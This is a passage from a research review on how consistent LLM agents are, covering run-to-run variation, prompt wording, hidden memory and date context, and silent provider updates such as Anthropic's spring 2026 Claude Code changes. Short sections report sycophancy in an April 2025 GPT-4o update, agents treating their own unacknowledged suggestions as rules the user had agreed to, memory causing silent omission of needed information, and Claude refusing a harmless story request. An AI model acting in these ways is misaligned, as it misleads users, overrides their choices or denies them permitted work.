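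Two runs can use the same tools in the same order and still do different things, because the agent also chooses the details of each action, such as search terms, dates and the text of messages. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the similarity of tool order and of these details separately. Six models carried out 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending a message, ten times each at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any differences began with the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the details. When two runs differed, the first difference appeared within the first two steps 60 per cent of the time.

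The stable order seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that order varies, but task length probably explains much of the difference. Even Yagubyan's hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, and an agent can't email Alice before looking up her address. GAIA questions can take many more steps, often with no required order.

Vague requests made the details vary more. The similarity of the details averaged 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call". In this experiment, the clarity of the task affected the details more than the choice of model did.

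Yagubyan found that variation in the order of tools was linked to failure, while variation in the details was not. Where the order was most stable, 90 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61 per cent where it was least stable. However, the scoring checked only certain key details and accepted many variations in the rest, so details may matter more than this result suggests. Searching for "Alice" or "alice" makes no difference if the contact list ignores capital letters, but searching a bank export up to 30 November instead of 1 December may change whether an invoice counts as paid. The models were also fairly old (the newest was Claude Sonnet 4), and Yagubyan notes that simulated tools may make agents look more consistent than they would be with real ones.

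All these experiments repeat the same task. The bookkeeper has a new folder each week, so she also needs to know whether the agent will handle different folders in a similar way. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (August 2026), Banerjee and Raichura compared consistency on the same task with consistency across tasks, using about 9,200 recorded attempts at software repairs. They described each attempt by 12 features, including the number of steps, the errors, and how much of the attempt went to searching, viewing and editing files. They trained a statistical model to predict success from these features, then worked out how much each feature contributed to each prediction. They counted two attempts as similar if the same features pushed their predictions in the same direction. A consistency score of 1 means that all the attempts had the same pattern.

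| System | Similarity across different tasks | Similarity across attempts at the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The Llama agents were somewhat consistent when they repeated a task, but showed almost no consistency across different tasks. Watching one attempt the same repair five times would have taught an observer little about how it would approach a different one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally consistent in both cases.

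The sizes of these gaps depend heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, instead of their contributions to the prediction, the large gap between the Claude and Llama systems disappeared. All the Llama agents ran in the same harness, so the harness may account for some of their behaviour. The features count steps and errors but don't show whether an agent understood the problem. The study gives good reason to measure the two kinds of consistency separately, but the systems in it are too old to show how current agents compare.

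### Are the errors in longer runs less systematic?

Errors that follow a pattern are easier to anticipate than errors that don't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is of each kind. They split it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result over many runs, so it captures mistakes that recur. Variance is how far individual runs scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

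They took at least 30 runs for each question, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions and software repairs. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers then compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

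Variance can make up most of a model's error even when the model rarely fails. Suppose an agent makes a software test pass in nine runs out of ten. Its average result is 0.9, where 1 is perfect, so bias² is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The total error is 0.1, which leaves 0.09 for variance, or 90 per cent of the error. If the agent failed every time, variance's share would be zero. For a single pass-or-fail test, the share equals the success rate, so it can rise because an agent has improved. This may affect comparisons between models of different sizes, where the results were mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Differences in success rate can't easily explain the comparison within the same question, because accuracy there was similar.

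When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, variance made up a smaller share of the error, so the finding doesn't mean that longer reasoning causes erratic errors. A run may be unusually long for its question because the model has made a mistake and is trying to correct it.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when capable AI systems fail on long tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For the bookkeeper, that would mean last week's mistakes are least useful for predicting this week's on the longest jobs, which are also the most tedious to check.

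### An agent that usually repeated its result

In a test of a newer model, results varied much less from run to run. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop computer tasks, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet column. Astra fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs and two more in four of the five. It never fully solved the other six.

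Astra succeeded in 218 of 250 runs, or 87 per cent. It solved 84 per cent of the tasks in all five runs, compared with the roughly half expected if it had had an 87 per cent chance of success on every task. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives an outcome consistency of 0.97. Astra's failures were also mostly systematic, since 30 of the 32 failed runs were on the six tasks it never solved. If each task counts as a single pass-or-fail test, variance accounts for only 5 per cent of the error.

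The steps Astra took to reach the result still varied, though usually not by much. Astra worked in batches of one or more actions, and for a typical task the longest of the five runs took one more batch than the shortest. Runs varied more on a task that involved tidying film titles, taking seven, six, five, six and two batches, though all five got full marks. The seven-batch run entered separate formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds, while the two-batch run selected all the rows, entered one formula for all of them and took 40 seconds.

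The simplest explanation for the contrast with the earlier studies is that Astra is a stronger model and most of these tasks were easy for it. If an agent is almost certain to solve a task, its results can't vary much between runs. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that agents were still far from that point on realistic tasks. Astra may have reached it on 42 of these 50 tasks.

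The tasks were also short, at about six batches and 90 seconds each, so an early difference had little time to grow. The score depended on the final state of the computer, so different routes could earn the same mark. The environment was unusually stable because each run had the same virtual machine set-up and the researchers had screened the tasks for dependence on the internet. The agents in the GAIA tests, by contrast, worked on the live web.

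The experiment with faster screenshots suggests that the environment affects consistency even for Astra. When the delay was cut to a few thousandths of a second, the number of tasks Astra solved in some runs but not others rose from two to five out of 50, though a change that small could be due to chance.

The studies differ in their models, tasks, harnesses and surroundings at once, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. Repeated runs of Astra on GAIA would help, as would repeated runs on the longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0. Astra took about 15 minutes per task there at the same reasoning setting and scored 68 per cent instead of 91.

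## Small changes in wording and hidden context

Most of the experiments so far repeated exactly the same request. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's behaviour caused by changes in wording or format that leave the meaning the same. For example, the bookkeeper types "Reconcile these invoices and flag anything unpaid" one Friday and "can you match the invoices to the bank export and list any with no payment" the next, and expects the assistant to handle both requests the same way. Prompt sensitivity affects most users more than variation between exact repeats does, because they rarely send the same text twice.

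### How a rewording shifts the probabilities

Rewording a sentence changes its tokens even when the meaning stays the same, so the model's scores for the next token will usually change at least slightly. A typo can split a familiar word into several unusual tokens. In a multiple-choice question, a model may be biased towards a particular letter, so moving the right answer from C to A can change how likely the model is to choose it.

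Suppose the agent must decide whether a payment of £499.98 settles an invoice for £500, and the next token will be "matched" or "flagged". With one wording of the request, "matched" scores 2.0 and "flagged" 1.8. With another, the scores are swapped. At temperature 1, the chance of a flag rises from 45 to 55 per cent, which the bookkeeper would hardly notice. At temperature zero, the first wording always produces a match and the second always produces a flag, rounding errors aside. Turning off sampling therefore makes each request repeatable, but it can also let a slight effect of wording reverse the decision every time.

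### From formatting tests to newer models

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial changes to a prompt's format, such as its separators, capital letters and spacing, could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Same Question, Different Answers*. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similarly large effect from rewording, with a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

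*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models released in 2024 on questions that were each asked with ten different prompts. A separate test kept the prompt fixed and rearranged the answer options so that the correct answer was always A, then always B, and so on. The paper's summary reports accuracy swings of up to 10 per cent from rewording on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with up to ten options, and up to 6.1 per cent from reordering the options on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. The detailed results include larger swings, of up to 15.2 per cent from rewording and 29.2 per cent from reordering for one Mistral model.

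Accuracy alone can hide changes in individual answers. When asked who was on the $500 bill, Llama 3.1 70B chose William McKinley after one prompt and Benjamin Franklin after another. If the answer to a different question changes from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Nalbandyan and colleagues also measured how often pairs of answers to the same question agreed. Across prompts on MMLU-Pro, the pairs agreed about 71 per cent of the time for Llama 3.1 70B and 72 per cent for the older Llama 3 70B, even though the newer model was 6.6 points more accurate.

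Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in free-form answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four test sets, discarded rewordings that failed automatic checks of meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models with sampling turned off. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3 per cent right in the original wording and an average of 37.4 per cent across all wordings. Yet for 30 per cent of the questions, its answers to the different wordings received at least two different grades ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted"). Rounding errors on OpenAI's servers may account for some of those changes. In the Qwen3 family, which ranged from very small to medium-sized models, larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent.

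Typos and similar errors reduced the accuracy of two stronger models more than paraphrases did. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and recorded how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind. When GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 percentage points on average, and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. With typos, extra spaces and similar errors, they lost 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. The researchers suggest that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by tidying its language. People's own rewordings, which contain slips and abbreviations, could therefore reduce accuracy more than these paraphrases did. Each figure comes from a single run, so it includes some run-to-run variability.

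Models seem especially sensitive to the wording of instructions about the form of an answer. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and varied how they worded the request. The table shows how often 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning off, gave answers of the requested length.

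| Wording (N is the number of words) | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.2% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 27.9% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

All five people who read the first two versions took both to require exactly N words. Few people would write the last version, so the 18.7 per cent figure is weak evidence about everyday use. But in a related test with nine of the models, success also fell from 54.9 to 36.7 per cent when the instruction was the ordinary English sentence "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N".

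Short, positively worded instructions don't always work best. When Zhan and colleagues asked for output in JSON, a data format that programs read, the "avoid" version worked best, at 20.6 per cent compared with 13.1 per cent for the positive one. Asking a model which wording to use may not help. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can produce variations of a prompt but can't tell which will work best.

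Some behaviour is stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. It found no statistically reliable shift in the models' choices across 262 reworded questions.

### Rewordings compared with technical faults

Rabanser and colleagues also included rewordings in their tests of agents on GAIA's open-ended questions and tau-bench's customer-service tasks. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They scored each agent with this formula:

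prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on original tasks, up to a maximum of 1

An agent whose success rate falls from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.9. Because the formula compares averages, an agent still scores 1 if it fails eight tasks it used to solve and solves eight it used to fail.

The researchers used the same kind of ratio to score how well agents coped with technical faults. They introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 per cent of tool calls. Most agents scored close to 1 on this test, while their scores for rewordings varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle genuine technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in a request.

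The rewording test was more severe than the fault test, though. In the published code outline, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of success. All three attempts fail about one time in ten, so only about 2 per cent of all calls would end in a fault that the agent has to handle, whereas the rewordings affected every task. The results show that rewording can cause real losses, but they are weaker evidence that agents generally cope better with faults than with rewording.

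When tasks were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording matters less on tau-bench because only a few sequences of actions make sense there. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for something else and build on what it finds. The bookkeeper's request falls somewhere between the two because the files are fixed but she leaves the method to the agent.

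The newest models generally showed modest improvements. Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether its steady results on repeated desktop tasks would hold if someone reworded the tasks.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Some of the largest effects in this research may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model replies "Paris" to one prompt and "The capital is Paris" to a reworded version. A program that accepts only the exact answer "Paris" will mark the second reply wrong. Other methods score the probabilities the model gives to each option rather than its reply, and these may not reflect what it would have written.

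Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rule-based scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. Under the usual rules, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was about half a point. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the rules already recognised equivalent expressions.

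Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers. On 27 per cent of the questions, whether the answer was marked right depended on which of the 12 templates was used. All 12 led to the same mark on the other 73 per cent, which the researchers take as evidence that wording has little effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the mark varied between templates on 48 per cent of questions. These figures come from two fairly small models, but rigid scoring can't explain them, because people did the marking.

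The dispute is therefore partly about whether average or individual results matter. Someone choosing between two models can rely on stable averages. But the bookkeeper has one folder and one wording, and she can't tell from an average whether this week's phrasing produced a wrong answer.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models used as judges often changed their verdicts when researchers reworded their instructions. Hua and colleagues found that a second judge model gave nearly the same results as the first, but that check doesn't show whether rewording the judge's instructions would change the results. Rigid marking is also sometimes appropriate. If the bookkeeper's accounting program accepts only "UNPAID", an agent that writes "not yet paid" has failed, even if a person would understand it.

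### What the model receives besides the message

Even if the bookkeeper pastes last Friday's request word for word, the model may receive a different input. The harness combines her message with other text, such as standing instructions, notes from earlier chats, retrieved pages, the date and the conversation so far. She may see little of this, and the provider can change some of it without her knowledge. Two requests that look identical to her can therefore give different results even on a deterministic system.

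The date is an obvious example of hidden context because it changes every day. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that changing only the hidden date altered the accuracy of nine models by up to 6 per cent on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 per cent on mathematics. In one comparison, however, the standard deviation across dates was just 0.78 per cent of the average accuracy, the same as when the researchers reworded the standing instructions.

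*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) gives reason to doubt that ordinary dates matter much. It compared accuracy on randomly chosen dates between 2024 and 2026 with accuracy on a baseline date. Only two of the 192 comparisons passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than expected by chance, and one of those was an improvement. Neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. However, even a drop of 9.4 percentage points only just passed the threshold, so the tests could easily have missed smaller effects.

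Memory can change an answer more directly, because it contains statements about the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to models' memory and then asked an unrelated question. This led the models to omit, without saying so, information that the user needed for a decision. If the bookkeeper once asked for a shorter covering note, a later note might not mention that six files would not open.

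The user may never have expressed the stored preference. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT stores, found that most memories were close to what people had written, but about 9 per cent had weak or no support in the user's messages. After one person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that when agents stored their own suggestions that users had never acknowledged, they recorded 86 to 100 per cent of them as confirmed information. An invoice agent might propose ignoring differences under £1, get no reply, and apply the rule from then on as though the bookkeeper had agreed.

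*Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) found that relevant memories generally made answers more accurate. Irrelevant memories brought no clear benefit, but models still often repeated them in their replies.

The conversation so far is part of the input too. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), Llama 3.1 gave a different kind of answer to some questions depending on what had come before. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models in which a user revealed a request bit by bit. Performance across six kinds of task was on average 39 per cent lower than when the user gave the complete request in one message.

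Most of that fall came from greater variation between conversations. The researchers defined unreliability as the gap between a model's best and worst results on the same task. According to *SeDT* (2026), a later paper on the problem, unreliability rose by 112 per cent, while the best results fell by only 16 per cent. A model could often still do the task, but its success was much harder to predict. If it went wrong early on, it tended not to recover.

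*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a smaller effect in systems that look up documents before they answer. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7 per cent when users supplied the details over several messages, and unreliability rose by 47 per cent. For some of these systems, repeating the earlier information nearly closed the gap. The bookkeeper may therefore get steadier results by putting the whole request in one message than by asking the assistant partway through to ignore the credit notes.

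### When wording should make a difference

Some sensitivity to wording is necessary, because a small change in wording can change the request. "Flag unpaid invoices" and "flag overdue invoices" differ by one word, but an agent that treated them alike would get at least one of them wrong. A user who writes "have a quick look" wants less work done than one who writes "go through every line." A stored preference is also supposed to change later answers.

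Researchers try to test only changes in wording that keep the meaning the same, but this is hard to verify. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and the reviewers agreed that the two versions had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the test set. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, people rated how far pairs of instructions required the same task, and the average score was only 76 out of 100.

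Rewording can also make a task easier or harder. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which does two steps of the reasoning for the agent. In *SCORE*, one prompt told models to reply with only a single letter, and it reduced accuracy so sharply that *SCORE* excludes it from the main analysis. That prompt may have discouraged the models from working through the question first, which would make it a slightly different request.

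One way to judge whether a change in wording should matter is to ask whether a careful colleague would act differently. He would ignore an extra space or a different order of options. If the bookkeeper sent a hurried message full of typos, he might send a shorter reply, but he would still flag the same invoices. The test helps less when the request is vague. If she writes "flag anything odd" instead of "flag anything unpaid", one careful colleague might add duplicate invoices and a supplier's new bank details, while another might assume she meant the usual list.

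## Changes to the model or product that users are not told about

A provider can change the model, the harness (including the text it adds to messages) or the serving system from one week to the next. A change is silent if the provider doesn't tell users about it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sets a strict standard for telling users, which requires the provider to publicly link the change to a named version and a date.

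### What can change under the same name

A provider can change almost any part of a product without renaming it. This table gives invented examples of how such changes might affect the Friday reconciliation.

| What the provider changes | What the bookkeeper might see |
|---|---|
| Weights, the fitted numbers that make up the model | The agent treats small differences in amount more strictly |
| Standing instructions | The covering note gets shorter and leaves out the files that would not open |
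| Default reasoning effort | The job finishes sooner, but the agent misses more split payments |
| Memory handling | The agent loses track of why it set a payment aside |
| Automatic choice of model | A smaller model does the work on some Fridays |
| Safety filters | The agent refuses to read a file of bank details |
| Serving code | A few lines come out garbled |

A provider can change the weights by training the model further, or by storing them with fewer digits so that the model is cheaper to run. The other changes leave the weights alone. Some parts also differ between companies that offer the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. (An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.)

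Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine model providers disclose. Eight publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices much more thoroughly than changes in the behaviour of existing models. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version of a model the chatbot uses. One person did all the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence afterwards.

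### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. These also affected Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which influences how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

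On March 26, Anthropic tried to make old sessions faster and cheaper to resume. The agent's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software should have deleted the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits early, because the servers had to reprocess text they could otherwise have reused. The company fixed the bug on April 10.

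These long-idle sessions were routine for some people, although Anthropic described them as a corner case. In a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. The company therefore added a standing instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the standing instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. Because the figure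 comes from a single evaluation, it is weak evidence of how much the instruction harmed other kinds of work.

Suppose the bookkeeper had used Cowork every Friday that spring, and all three changes reached her.

| Fridays in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| March 6, 13 and 20 | Lower reasoning effort |
| March 27 and April 3 | Lower reasoning effort, plus lost reasoning if she resumed a session after more than an hour |
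| April 10 | None, once the day's bug fix reached her |
| April 17 | Brevity instruction, one day after the release of a new model |
| April 24 | None |

In eight weeks, she would have worked with several different set-ups. Two of them lasted for only one Friday before April 24, and she would have encountered the bug only if she had taken a long lunch. Anthropic says that across all its users, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline because each change affected different people at different times.

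Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither everyday use by its staff nor its tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments made the March 26 bug harder to find, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Even with access to the code, the version history and reports from many people, the company struggled to tell a real change from ordinary variability.

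Anthropic explained its reasons for the effort change in a message inside the product, then added notices at startup and a visible effort selector. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) therefore overstates the case in saying that the company silently degraded the product for seven weeks, although about seven weeks did pass between the first change and the full explanation. Anthropic's account mentions no similar notice for the brevity instruction, and the company could not have told users about the bug before anyone found it.

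Most users kept the medium setting despite the notices. A message about reasoning effort doesn't help people much if they can't work out what it means for their own tasks. The bookkeeper could have understood the message without foreseeing that the agent would miss more split payments.

Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains told LeadDev that when companies don't announce changes, developers have to guess whether a problem comes from their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from reading files before acting to editing them straight away. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, although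 Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report.

### Earlier cases

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported large drops on some tasks, including recognising prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in that test was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would seem to have lost an ability it may never have had. They also pointed out that the later version lost marks on the programming test for putting formatting symbols around its code, even if the code was correct.

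These criticisms apply to the study's findings about ability more than to its findings about predictability, since the extra symbols would still break a program that ran the code directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study compared openly different versions, so it does not show that a model changed silently under a fixed version name.

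In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o but kept the model's name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had already made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since its launch the previous May. OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday, April 25. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who used ChatGPT on Friday, Monday morning and Wednesday could have used three different set-ups.

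OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results, and its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

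With GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, the model behind a reply can change from one message to the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a router selects a fast model or a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". When a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over. OpenAI also said it continuously trains the router on signals such as which replies people prefer and when they switch models themselves, so the same message could go to a different model a month later.

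OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents automatic routing between models as a convenience, because people no longer need to pick the right model for each task. OpenAI disclosed the router, but knowing about it doesn't let users predict which model it will choose. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the switching also malfunctioned at launch, when OpenAI unexpectedly removed older models from ChatGPT.

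Faults in serving code can change an assistant's behaviour. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, dates the longest from August 5 to September 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's later explanation. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted output on misconfigured servers, and the third was in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

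At the worst hour, on August 31, the routing bug affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Kellogg (2025) points out in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. One person could therefore get a long series of poor replies while a colleague who sent the same requests got none, and each might have doubted the other's account.

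### Why one user cannot settle the matter

A complaint from July 2026 shows how hard it is for a user to identify a change. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, reports that Claude seemed to refuse more of his requests over several weeks. Claude would not help with a short story in which aliens present evidence against some religious claims. When he started a new conversation with the same model and prompts, Claude helped without objecting. Grush guesses that Anthropic had tightened its safety rules. His repeat shows that at least part of what he saw could be run-to-run variability. It doesn't rule out a change, because a stricter model might still help sometimes, for example by refusing such a request half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

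To tell these possibilities apart, he would need many runs before and after the suspected change. Statisticians usually plan such a test around two risks. A significance level of 5 per cent means that if nothing has changed, the test will raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A power of 80 per cent means that if the success rate really has changed by the assumed amount, the test will detect it 80 per cent of the time. With those choices, the number of runs needed is roughly:

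runs per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the old and new versions, and 7.85 follows from the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Because the difference in success rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the required number of runs.

| Fall in success rate | Runs needed per version | Time at one run a week |
|---|---|---|
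| From 80% to 60% | about 80 | a year and a half per version |
| From 80% to 77% | about 2,900 | 56 years per version |

The brevity instruction in Claude Code lasted four days. Even if it had cut the success rate from four in five to three in five, the bookkeeper couldn't have established this from her own Friday runs. A provider needs fewer runs than the formula gives if it tests both versions on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. The bookkeeper can do this only if the old version is still available and she has kept the old folders.

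Pooling complaints from many users has a different problem, because some users will see repeated failures by chance alone. Suppose 100,000 people each run an agent five times in a week, and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. About 5,800 people will see at least three failures, and many may conclude that something has changed. If the success rate falls to 77 per cent, the number rises to about 8,400. In principle, complaints should reveal that increase, but only some of the people affected will complain, and the number of complaints also depends on the news, the time of year and what people are using the agent for.

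Rewording a request makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a researcher tests two versions of an agent with two wordings of the same request, running each combination equally often.

| Success rate | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Version B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the overall average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The researcher can split this variance into three parts.

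| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within runs | Average of p(1 − p) over the four combinations: (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 4 | 0.175 | 83% |
| Wording | Average squared distance from the version's own average: (0.1² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 | 0.025 | 12% |
| Version | Squared distance of each version's average from the overall average: 0.1² | 0.01 | 5% |

The update lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points but accounts for only 5 per cent of the variation between individual runs. A company that runs the agent 1,000 times will still get about 200 more failures, but most of the differences someone sees in a handful of runs will be due to chance.

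The user can even conclude that version B is better. If she used the second wording with version A and happened to switch to the first after the update, her success rate would rise from 0.7 to 0.8, although version B is worse with both wordings. Keeping the wording fixed prevents this mistake, but the size of the drop still depends on the wording. The success rate falls by 10 percentage points with the first wording, which would take about 200 runs per version to detect, and by 30 points with the second, which would take about 40.

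### Detecting changes from outside

Researchers have developed cheaper ways to detect changes, mostly by testing whether a model's output has changed at all rather than whether it has got worse. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the service under test and one from a trusted reference. The reference can be a copy of a model whose weights are public, or replies that the tester saved earlier from the same service.

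Their preferred test lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It does this for pairs within each set and for pairs that take one reply from each:

difference = average match within set 1 + average match within set 2 − 2 × average match between the sets

Suppose replies within each set match at 20 positions on average. If replies from different sets also match at 20, the difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20), or zero. If they match at only 15, the difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15), or 10. To judge whether 10 is more than chance would produce, the software can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two new sets and count how often the difference is at least 10.

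In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models by storing the weights with fewer digits or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected these changes with a median probability of 77.4 per cent at a 5 per cent significance level. In summer 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 gave different output from that of the weights Meta had published.

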